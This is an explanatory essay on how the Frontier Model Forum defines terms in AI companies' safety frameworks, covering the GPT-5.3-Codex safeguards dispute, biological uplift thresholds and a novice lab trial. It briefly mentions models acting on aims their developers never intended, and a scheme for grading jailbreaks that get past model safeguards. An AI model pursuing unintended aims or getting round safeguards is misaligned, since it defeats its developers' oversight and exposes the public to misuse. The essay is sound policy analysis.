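# The Frontier Model Forum as an Interpreter of AI Safety Terms

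## What the Forum is and why its definitions matter

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation through which six large AI developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) work on the safety and security of their most capable models. Each company has published a frontier AI framework, a policy that states which severe risks it tests its models for, at what point it will act on the results, and what it will then do. These policies rely on a few terms, such as "threshold", "safeguard" and "evaluation", that are often loosely defined. Since 2023 the Forum has issued papers on how its members understand and use these terms. Nobody has to follow the papers, but the definitions matter because no one can tell whether a company kept its promise without first deciding what the words in it mean.

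### One clause, two readings

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, with a system card (the safety report that accompanies a release). In the card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI wrote that this was the first model it was treating as "High capability" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier AI framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but was "activating the associated safeguards" anyway.

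The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the framework as calling for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer never intended. It saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI's position, already set out in the system card, was that the extra safeguards are required only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

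An outsider cannot determine whether OpenAI kept its promise. OpenAI broke it if a High rating alone requires the safeguards, but kept it if they are required only when the rating and long-range autonomy occur together, and the model really lacks that autonomy. More testing of the model's hacking skills will not help, because the disagreement is about what a sentence in the framework means. OpenAI's reading also introduces the term "long-range autonomy", which needs its own definition of how long and how independently a model must act. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the newsletter modelrepublic, OpenAI admits that it has no robust way to assess such autonomy. OpenAI's staff may have intended this reading when they wrote the framework, but the company supplied it in the same report that announced the release, so outsiders cannot tell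 whether it was clarifying the rule or changing it.

The wording also matters legally. California requires AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish a framework for how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks (Fortune, August 2026), and the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the state's AI safety law.

Other companies' policies raise the same difficulty. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* places conditions on developing or releasing a model once evaluations indicate that it would "substantially contribute" to one of the catastrophes Meta has identified. Two careful people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model's contribution would be substantial.

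### How the frameworks spread and what they contain

Frontier AI frameworks are a new kind of document. Governments and companies publicly backed the idea in May 2024, when companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Among other things, the companies agreed to set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, to keep checking that their safeguards were adequate, and to explain what role, if any, outsiders play in assessing their models.

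In November 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's brief *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* counted "only a handful" of firms that had published a framework, and pointed to Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller developer, Magic. By February 2026, every Forum member had a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*.

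The Components brief was the Forum's attempt to define such a document. The Forum's staff drew on the Seoul commitments, the members' own policies and expert advice, and described the result as a "preliminary consensus among member firms". The brief lists five components, roughly in the order a company would use them.

A company begins by identifying risks. The Forum asks it to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyber attacks, and to explain how it forms an accurate picture of them, for instance by tracing the steps through which someone could use a model to cause harm. The company then sets thresholds. These have mostly been capability thresholds, meaning specific abilities at which a model without protections may pose an unacceptable risk. The Forum describes such abilities as a proxy for risk. The proxy is appealing because a tester can find out what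 a model can do far more easily than how likely a catastrophe is. The next component, assessment, sets out how and how often the company will test whether a model has reached a threshold. Mitigation covers the measures at each threshold, from guarding the model against theft to limiting misuse after release. The last component, governance, covers who checks that the company follows its own policy and how the company may change it.

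A reader can use the brief as a checklist to see whether any company's framework has all five parts. The brief is much less helpful on what each part requires. For example, the Forum suggests an assessment at every "2x, 4x, or 6x increase in capabilities on relevant dimensions", but gives no unit for measuring such an increase.

The most consequential promise in a framework is what the company will do if a model passes a threshold before adequate safeguards exist. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a key requirement of the Seoul commitments but words it two ways in the same brief. In the main text, companies commit to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment". In the summary table, they commit "to pause development or deployment to the public". A company that kept training a dangerous model but held back its release would satisfy the table. A company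 that slowed both activities without stopping either would not, though it might satisfy the main text, where the restrictions are only examples of appropriate action. Probably nobody at the Forum intended a difference, but a regulator or journalist judging a specific case would have to choose which wording to apply.

### The organisation and its publications

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. In an early statement, the Forum called itself "one vehicle" for discussion and action on AI safety across companies. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, listed the same six members when he testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026. In November 2026, the Forum published a new text alongside supportive statements from every member except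 Meta, though the lack of a statement is weak evidence that Meta had left.

Member firms fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board. The Forum's mission page lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. Under the second mandate, the Forum has allocated more than $10 million for research and evaluations, as Meserole (2026) told the subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape*. The third mandate led to an agreement in March 2025 under which members tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats against them, and "capabilities of concern", according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page.

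The Forum's papers defining terms belong mainly to its first mandate, but information sharing also gives members a practical reason to want them. Companies that warn one another about capabilities of concern need at least a rough shared idea of which capabilities are concerning.

Most of these papers are issue briefs, short statements on a single concept or practice. Since April 2025 the Forum has also written technical reports, longer surveys of how members carry out some part of their frameworks. It publishes comments to government agencies and news about itself as well. The table counts the briefs and technical reports in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list as of September 2026.

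| Year | Issue briefs | Technical reports | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 | Red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) |
| 2024 | 7 | 0 | Training compute, security, safety evaluations, components of frameworks, cyber defence |
| 2025 | 4 | 4 | Thresholds, capability assessments, biological risk, mitigations, third-party assessments |
| 2026, to 31 July | 6 | 1 | AI agents, cyber risks, multilingual testing, incident reporting, copying of models through their outputs |

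The annual total rose from one paper in 2023 to seven in 2024 and eight in 2025, and there were seven more in the first seven months of 2026. Between November 2024 and August 2025, the Forum covered the general vocabulary of the frameworks almost term by term. In 2026 it turned mostly to specific technologies and threats, such as the security of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and tests for CBRN and cyber risks in languages other than English. Only one of that year's seven papers, the February report on cyber risks, has frontier AI frameworks in its title.

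### Describing, recommending and ruling

When the Forum writes about a word like "threshold", it may be describing what its members do, for example by observing that most of them have used capability thresholds. It may also be recommending a practice, such as by urging companies to give reasons for the thresholds they choose. Or it may be ruling on what a term means, for example by saying that a clause requires a certain safeguard and that a company broke its commitment by releasing a model without it.

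The Forum claims only to describe and recommend. On its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page, it says its purpose is to refine the concept of a frontier AI framework, establish best practices and offer guidance. On its home page, it similarly speaks of developing "shared understanding" about thresholds, evaluations and mitigations. It doesn't claim on either page the power to decide whether OpenAI kept its promise about GPT-5.3-Codex. Meserole used somewhat stronger language before the subcommittee, crediting the Forum with novel "practices and standards". He also pointed to a project at INCITS, an American committee for information technology standards, to turn frontier AI frameworks into a formal standard. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety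 Group Takes Shape*.

People can treat a text as authoritative even if its writers never claimed that authority. Lexicographers record how people use words, for example, and judges then cite the dictionary to settle what a contract means. Something similar could happen to the Forum's papers. Suppose an auditor has to decide whether a company's evaluation was good enough, and the company's own framework doesn't define what that means. The auditor might then use the definition in a paper that the company's trade body wrote with the company's agreement. If enough auditors, officials and developers do that, the definition becomes a de facto interpretation, which people follow in practice although nothing binds them to it.

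There is an obvious reason to doubt that it does happen. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute OpenAI explained its framework itself, in its own system card. If developers can always do this, the Forum's definitions may have little work left to do. Whether anyone relies on them is a matter of evidence about developers and governments. Whether anyone *could* rely on them is a matter of what the Forum wrote, and there four questions are worth putting to each text:

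1. Does it fix a meaning that a checker outside the company could apply?
2. Does it record disagreement?
3. Does it leave the decision to the developer?
4. Has the Forum kept it up to date?

A fair test of a usable definition is whether two people applying it independently would reach the same answer. The Forum plans to test its newest text this way. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a scheme for scoring jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, and the Forum will check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likened the scheme to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to grade software flaws. The Components brief would do badly on this test, because two people could easily agree that a company has a section on thresholds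 but disagree about whether the thresholds are "clear", the Forum's word.

A definition that hides disagreement seems more settled than it is. In the Components brief, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there was no "broad consensus" on which dangers a framework should cover beyond CBRN and cyber risks. It gives increasingly autonomous systems as an example of an unsettled danger, but does not record which members held which view. Autonomy was central to OpenAI's defence fifteen months later.

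The brief repeatedly uses phrases such as "as appropriate" and "to the extent possible", and in nearly every instance the developer judges what is appropriate. A company could therefore decline to disclose something and still be following the Forum's advice. Some of these phrases are defensible, because the science was immature, companies differ, and publishing every detail of a developer's safeguards would help people trying to defeat them.

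Applying the Forum's texts to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows the need for updating most clearly. In 2024 the Forum described capability thresholds as the abilities at which an unprotected model may pose unacceptable risk, and asked companies to state their measures "at each threshold". This favours the Midas Project, since it suggests that reaching the threshold is enough to require safeguards. The Forum's February 2026 report summarised the same approach with an extra condition. Thresholds there trigger "additional scrutiny and/or safeguards", and companies add safeguards when a model has reached one "and an AI system could enable serious harm without them". This is more consistent with OpenAI's position that a High rating alone did not require every safeguard. The later passage is a brief summary and may not mark a deliberate change of view. Still, a checker who had only the 2026 text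 would first ask what harm the system could do without safeguards, rather than expect them as soon as the model reached the threshold, as the 2024 text suggests.

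## When help to a non-expert counts as significant biological uplift

The Forum has come closest to a shared definition in biology. All six members worry that a model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. People in the field call such help "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with other available resources. The main text on uplift is the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief that draws on discussions with member firms and experts from universities and government.

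### The shared threshold

The Forum observed that its members' frameworks mostly contain "slight variations" on one threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly enable people "with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats", compared with other available resources. Anyone applying the threshold has to determine who receives the help, how much help the model gives, what the person could have done without it, and whether the person could complete the work in practice.

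Reaching the threshold does not by itself make a model too dangerous to release. The Frontier Model Forum reasoned that information alone may not get someone past practical obstacles, such as finding a laboratory, so it advised developers to use the threshold mainly to decide whether to assess the model further or add safeguards. It also described thresholds at the start of the brief as marking when a model may require "additional scrutiny and/or safeguards". The Forum used this phrase, which favours OpenAI's reading, nine months before the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, so it can't have coined it in response.

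### Six companies' wordings

In an appendix, the Forum listed each member's own threshold as of May 2025. The table breaks down the wordings that concern people without advanced training. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Company and level | Who receives the help | How much help | Compared with | What the person could then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" | "material uplift" | "other publicly available research or tools" | "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon" |
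| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with "basic STEM backgrounds", funding and up to a year | "significantly assist" | "2023-level online resources" | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons |
| Google DeepMind | "a low-resourced actor" | "significantly assist", with "a substantial increase in ability" | Not stated | "cause a mass casualty event" |
| Meta | "Small cells" of low or moderate skill | No term of degree | Not stated | "succeed at complex chemical and biological workflows"; "consistently execute" complex laboratory protocols |
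| Microsoft, High | A "medium-skilled actor", for example with a STEM education | "meaningful uplift" | Not stated | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat |
| Microsoft, Critical | "a low-skilled actor" | "significantly lowers the barriers" | Not stated | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat |
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "tools available in 2021", with unlimited access | "create known biological or chemical threats" |

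The companies differ in how they define the person receiving help. Someone with an engineering degree might be a novice to OpenAI but medium-skilled to Microsoft, which has a separate, higher level for people with less training. Google specifies limited resources but not expertise, so a trained biologist with no money would fit its wording but not Amazon's. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that its members fully agree only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled people. Some members also have thresholds for experts, such as Anthropic's CBRN-4, which concerns state programmes with expert teams.

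The Forum wrote that "all" thresholds describe uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but Meta's entry in the Forum's own appendix uses none of these words. Someone applying Meta's threshold would check whether people succeed, while someone applying the other five companies' thresholds would also have to judge how large an improvement is. The Forum treats the three adjectives as nearly equivalent, but nobody has established that Amazon's "material" means the same amount of help as OpenAI's "meaningful".

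The choice between "or" and "and" could also matter. Under Anthropic's 2025 wording, it was enough for a model to help someone obtain, produce *or* deploy a weapon, while Amazon's requires that the person can produce *and* deploy one. A model that helped greatly with production but not with deployment could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and stay below Amazon's, even if both companies had the same test results and agreed on what "significant" meant.

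In the appendix, three companies each name a different baseline to compare the model with. OpenAI's is the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic's is the online resources of 2023, though it is unclear from the wording whether those include that year's chatbots. Amazon's is whatever research and tools are publicly available, which now include other companies' models. In a footnote, the Frontier Model Forum attributed a baseline like Amazon's to Meta, but it is missing from Meta's entry in the appendix. The choice of baseline can reverse a result. If a rival's public chatbot already gives the same help, a new model adds nothing by Amazon's baseline but may add a great deal by OpenAI's.

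The Forum saw drawbacks in both a moving baseline and a fixed one. If the baseline moves forward each year, each new model may appear to add little while the total help available keeps growing. If it stays fixed at a particular year, it may become a poor guide to the risk a new model adds. The Forum did not settle the question, and the same dispute arises over thresholds outside biology.

Only Amazon and Meta include practical success in their wording, with "reliably" and "consistently". The Forum suggested that an assessment of feasibility should consider every step a person would need to complete and any obstacles, including those unrelated to AI. That would make a finding more realistic, but would also make it depend on facts a model developer doesn't control, such as how carefully suppliers check their customers.

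### What the brief leaves to the developer

The brief is more candid than the Forum's 2024 brief on the components of frameworks. Its appendix shows which company holds which position, and the Forum stated that "significant" has no agreed definition. It wrote that, in practice, developers "must still exercise judgment" about how much uplift is acceptable and how much calls for action. It warned that this subjectivity may make safety benchmarks hard to compare across companies, and suggested that it "may be useful" to agree on a meaning later.

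Elsewhere in the brief, the Forum came a little closer to a definition, writing that a model is thought to cross a critical threshold when its help "meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources, or time" that a low-skilled person would normally need. An evaluator can tell from this what to measure, but not how large the reduction must be or what to conclude if a model saves a person time without making success more likely.

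The second gap concerns evidence. The Frontier Model Forum advised developers to combine several evaluations because one result is unlikely to be conclusive, but conceded that it "remains unclear which precise combination of evidence is needed". It listed five abilities as strong indicators that a model may have reached the threshold, ranging from expert-level scientific reasoning about threats to carrying out biological research autonomously. Evaluators are supposed to check whether the model performs these tasks "significantly better" than the baseline resources, so the test for significant uplift relies on the same undefined word. The Forum also didn't say how many of the five abilities a model must have. Two companies could find the same three abilities in their models and disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed, even though both had followed the brief.

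Few developers had published a study that measured uplift directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers, including four Forum members, and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources and the other also had a Claude model without safeguards. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The comparison probably covers only recent models, because it omits a human study of written tasks that OpenAI published in January 2024. A better plan on paper also does not show that the people who wrote it could succeed in a laboratory.

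### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised controlled trial of whether large language models (LLMs) help novices complete tasks that together stand in for making a virus. The tasks used harmless materials. The Forum helped pay for the study, and its executive director sat on the advisory board, which commented on the design and authorised publication. Staff from all six member companies helped with design or operations. According to the paper, funders had no authority over the design, and the assessors didn't know which participants had used AI.

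The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but the researchers blocked LLMs for the first group of 76. The other 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous content. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, or about four weeks of full-time work.

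The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

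Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. This analysis uses more of the data than the main result but deserves less weight, because they chose it after the trial.

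Other results look better for AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A company could accurately cite the main result to argue that its models gave no significant uplift, while a critic could just as accurately cite the six days saved and point out that the Forum mentions "time" as something uplift may reduce.

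### Applying the six wordings to the trial

Suppose someone had to decide from this trial alone whether the models of mid-2025 had reached each company's threshold. The Frontier Model Forum recommends uplift studies to test whether a model can help non-experts, though it advises against relying on a single study.

OpenAI's wording fits the trial fairly well. Most participants had a technical background, and an internet without LLMs is similar to the tools available in 2021, apart from four more years of web pages and videos. The checker still couldn't tell whether a ratio of 1.4, with an interval that includes 1 (no effect), counts as "meaningful" assistance.

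The study matches Anthropic's 2025 wording less closely. The hypothetical attacker in that wording has up to a year, far longer than the participants had. More time might let people make better use of AI, or it might let those without AI catch up. The baselines may also differ, because the control group had no chatbots, while someone with the online resources of 2023 might have had early ones.

The trial's control group is the wrong one for Amazon. The public tools of 2025 included several chatbots, so the relevant comparison is between people using Amazon's model and people using its competitors'. Hong and colleagues didn't make that comparison or offer any of Amazon's models. Their design is also a problem for every company, because each developer has to decide about its own model and the trial can't separate what each model contributed when participants could switch freely between three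 companies' models.

Anyone applying Google's or Microsoft's wording would have to choose a baseline, because the appendix gives none. Google's threshold also depends on the ability to cause a mass casualty event, and Microsoft's on the ability to deliver a weapon. The trial measured neither ability, and it also left out acquiring materials, which the researchers supplied.

Meta's wording gives the clearest answer. If about one person in twenty finishes the core sequence, novices are not "consistently" succeeding at complex work. Amazon's "reliably" would lead to the same conclusion whatever the baseline. These two words are therefore more useful here than the adjectives describing the size of the help, but only because the success rate was so low. In the cell culture task, 69% of people succeeded with AI. To judge that result, a checker would need to know what rate counts as consistent or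 reliable, and neither company gives one.

### A rise from 10% to 20%

The real trial is hard to judge partly because its results are so uncertain. If a perfect trial led everyone to agree that 10% of novices complete the work without a model and 20% with it, would that be significant uplift?

The result can be described as a doubling of the success rate, from 10% to 20%, or as a gain for only one person in ten, with four in five still failing. None of the six companies says whether to use the ratio or the difference between the two rates, or how large either has to be to count as significant.

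Statistical significance can't determine whether a model's help to a non-expert counts as significant uplift. It measures how easily chance could explain a result, and it depends on how many people take part. If 10% of people succeeded without the model and 20% succeeded with it, the difference would not pass the usual test with 50 people in each group, but would pass easily with 500, even though the model had given the same help.

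The words "reliably" and "consistently" don't settle the question either, because the checker could apply them to individuals or to groups. If a model raises the chance of success for a person working alone from 10% to 20%, that person's success is still unreliable. But Meta writes of "small cells", and if five people make separate, independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

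Whether an uplift is significant depends partly on how many people would attempt the work, how much harm they would do and how much risk is acceptable. If a model raises the chance of success from 10% to 20%, it would add five successes per decade on average if there were 50 attempts in that time, but only one per century if there were one attempt per decade. A doubling that seems tolerable in the second case could be disastrous in the first. A laboratory study can't settle these questions, and under the present wordings each developer judges them privately.

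The Forum's reluctance to name a figure is defensible, because a precise threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has passed it. When Hong and colleagues planned their trial, they expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and calculated that they needed about 75 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take about 217 people in each group. Developers could hardly run a trial that large for each new model. This is a reason not to rely on trials, but companies could still say which measure they use, what baseline they compare with and what size of effect would worry them. Anyone checking a decision could then see how much of it came from evidence and how much from judgement.

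### What has changed since May 2025

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier AI framework, it wrote that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. It didn't name the trial, but it may well be the one by Hong and colleagues, who published theirs six days before the announcement and thanked four Anthropic employees for their help.

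Anthropic applied stronger safeguards as a precaution while it remained unsure whether the uplift to non-experts was significant. If a company has safeguards in place anyway, the definition of "significant" matters less to outsiders for this threshold. It still matters to anyone who wants to persuade other companies or governments to act. Anthropic acknowledged that its internal uncertainty made for "a weak external case", and that its thresholds had done little to create consensus about the risks.

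Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, also changed the wording. It sets one threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones, which Anthropic's safety reports call CB-1 and CB-2. For non-novel weapons, the test is still whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. This threshold no longer includes the 2023 baseline or the allowance of up to a year, so a checker has fewer specifics to test against than in 2025. It is narrower in other ways, since the person must be able to create or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

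The threshold for novel weapons is far more specific than "significant" uplift, so a checker can at least picture what would cross it. In 2025 Anthropic's test was whether a model could "substantially uplift" the work of expert teams. Now Anthropic considers whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's example is a team that has, for instance, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes, but would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Notes to the policy define the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the scale of harm as comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

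The two tests can also produce different results for the same model. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not reached CB-2. The first finding would have met a threshold of significant uplift for such actors. Anthropic could reach both conclusions because a model can greatly help a team of specialists without being able to replace a specialist.

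More specific wording doesn't remove the need for judgement. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and found that Anthropic's decision on CB-2 rested mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model and looked for weaknesses. The model had fallen short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. Someone still has to decide when advice is good enough to replace a world-leading specialist's. Anthropic's policy assigns "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is an employee of the company.

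Anthropic still uses adjectives to describe uplift for non-novel weapons. In the safety report for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, it wrote that it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, it called the uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons "limited", with some uncertainty. A reader can't tell from the word alone how far "limited" is from "significant".

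Other entries in the Forum's appendix are also out of date. The appendix takes its Google wording from version 2.0 of Google's framework, and Google published a newer version in September 2025. Meta's newer *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses a "substantially contribute" test, which reintroduces the kind of judgement that the wording in the appendix largely avoided.

The Frontier Model Forum has not revised the table in its May 2025 brief, and it listed no newer edition as of 10 September 2026. In July 2026 it published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief on what may happen when AI agents operate specialised software for biological research. The new brief cites the 2025 one and warns that such combinations may "significantly expand access" for non-experts. It also recommends measuring how far models can "meaningfully assist" users in harmful activities, but it doesn't define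 "significantly" or "meaningfully".

In its newer brief, the Frontier Model Forum expects that future agents may carry out parts of biological work with little human involvement, a case that the 2025 threshold doesn't clearly fit. That threshold concerns help to "human individuals or groups", and testers measure it by comparing what people achieve with and without a model. If an agent does most of the work itself, the person's skill may hardly change even though the danger does. The Forum called for evaluations of what agents can do on their own but did not say how the results would count towards the threshold for non-experts.

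## Which kind of threshold, measured against which baseline

The six members' biological thresholds all concern what a model could help someone do. A developer could instead set its thresholds by the computing power used to train a model, or by how likely the model is to lead to a catastrophe. The Forum compared these options in February 2025, three months before its brief on biology.

### Four kinds of threshold

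The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers compute, risk, capability and outcome thresholds. If a developer worries that its next model could help someone attack a power grid, it could write a different rule for each kind of threshold.

Under a compute threshold, the developer would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Computing power is easy to measure, and models trained with more of it have so far tended to be more capable. But better algorithms can produce dangerous models with less computing power than people once expected. The rule could therefore miss a small, dangerous model while overloading evaluators with large, harmless ones. The Forum recommended using compute thresholds "at best" as an initial filter.

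A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a developer might refuse to release a model that adds more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a blackout costing $10 billion. This kind of threshold comes closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate such a probability reliably.

With a capability threshold, the developer might act once its model can find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that controls the grid. But the danger also depends on who can use the model and how, and a test of ability alone may miss these factors.

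An outcome threshold starts from the event the developer wants to prevent and scenarios for how someone could use a model to cause it. For example, the developer would act if the model could enable someone to cause a regional blackout they couldn't otherwise cause. Meta published its version of this approach four days before the Forum's brief. The approach keeps attention on the harm itself, though the Forum later noted that complete and realistic scenarios can be hard to write and test.

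### The case for capability thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum called capability thresholds "an effective compromise between risk and compute thresholds". They are more closely linked to risk than computing power is, and easier to measure than risk itself. The Forum thought outcome thresholds might also be a promising compromise, but most developers had chosen capability thresholds.

This argument is convincing about measurement, but it doesn't address how much risk is acceptable. The Forum defines a capability threshold as the point where risk may become unacceptable, so whoever chooses the capability must have some view of how much risk is too much. A developer with a capability threshold has made that judgement without publishing it. The Forum also said that thresholds in general set "clear boundaries for acceptable levels of risk", which is true of risk thresholds but not of the capability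 thresholds its members mostly use.

The Forum gave two reasons why developers can't yet set risk thresholds. The first is that they can't estimate the risk. Aviation regulators can cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such records, their systems may fail in new ways, and the harm depends on how people and institutions respond. The second is that setting a limit means weighing benefits against possible disasters, and the Forum thought people other than developers should help make that decision.

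Risk is hard to estimate. After eight weeks of laboratory work in the trial of 153 novices, it was still unclear whether AI had helped them complete the core tasks. If a company promised to keep the yearly risk below 1 in 10,000, nobody could check whether it had, and the company could adjust its estimate to fit the promise.

The need for wider discussion is a weaker reason for companies not to say how much risk they consider acceptable. It explains why a company shouldn't have the last word, but not why it should keep its working assumption private. The public can hardly debate a level of risk that no company has proposed. Meanwhile, companies keep releasing models, and each release involves a decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

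Four months later, the Forum put rough figures on severity in a technical report, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It wrote that the frameworks cover severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. It also pointed to the UK government's National Risk Register, which calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people. The Forum gave no matching figure for likelihood, so a reader can't tell how probable a company would let such an event become.

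### From capability to release

The June 2025 report describes a two-step scheme. A developer first checks whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum calls an "enabling capability threshold". If it has, the developer examines the risk more closely and considers stronger safeguards. The developer then uses the deployment threshold to decide whether the model, with those safeguards in place, is safe enough to release or train further.

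This "if-then" structure lets a developer avoid applying strong safeguards to models that don't need them, while deciding in advance what to do when a more capable model arrives. It also addresses the main weakness of capability thresholds, since a model may pass a deployment threshold when only a few employees can use it, even if it would fail once anyone could download it.

The Forum used the scheme to line up its members' different vocabularies:

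| Company | Capability threshold | Deployment threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "Critical Capability Thresholds" | Safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks" |
| Anthropic | "Capability Thresholds" | A "Safeguards Assessment" verifies that the company has adequately reduced the risks |
| Google | "Critical Capability Levels" | No example given |
| Meta | Capabilities "essential to enabling the realization of a threat scenario" | A rating of Moderate, High or Critical risk for the planned form of release |
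| Microsoft | "Capability Thresholds" | Measures "effectively reduce potential harms" |
| OpenAI | "Capability Thresholds" | "safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risk" |

The Forum's explanation helps readers see that Google's "levels" and Amazon's "thresholds" serve the same purpose, but it doesn't point out that OpenAI and Meta use "High" and "Critical" differently. OpenAI uses them for levels of ability, which it assesses before deciding whether its safeguards are good enough. Meta uses them for the risk a model would pose in the setting where Meta plans to release it. OpenAI can therefore rate a model Critical and release it without contradicting itself, whereas a Critical rating from Meta is already a judgement about the release.

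The right-hand column still depends on a level of acceptable risk, because nobody can say whether safeguards "sufficiently" or "appropriately" reduce a risk without some idea of how much may remain. The Forum wrote that developers combine their capability tests with the expected effectiveness of safeguards and with "societal resilience", meaning how well society could withstand the harm, but it did not say how to weigh these. A developer can use a capability threshold to begin its scrutiny without an agreed level of acceptable risk, but it still needs one to decide on release.

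### Fixed and marginal baselines

The June report also discussed the choice between a fixed and a moving baseline, which the biology brief had left open. With a moving baseline, a developer assesses marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to what is already possible with existing tools, including other companies' models.

The Frontier Model Forum added to its earlier objections to both fixed and marginal baselines. A fixed baseline gives everyone a clear and consistent standard, but it could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on, and developers may not be able to keep to it without industry-wide standards. A fixed baseline also doesn't account for changes in the world unrelated to AI. A marginal baseline adapts to such changes, but a single irresponsible release can shift it for everyone else.

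The table gives the members' positions as the Forum described them in June 2025. Several have since revised their frameworks.

| Company | What it compares a model with | What it may do if a rival has weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Other publicly available research and existing tools | No separate clause listed |
| Anthropic | A fixed 2023 baseline, when assessing a model before safeguards | Reconsider its required safeguards, if it stays more conservative than the rival and argues for regulation |
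| Google | Other widely available models, when adjusting its security levels | Make its own adoption of the framework's protocols depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models; it looks for "net new" outcomes | No separate clause listed |
| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including models that anyone can download | No separate clause listed |
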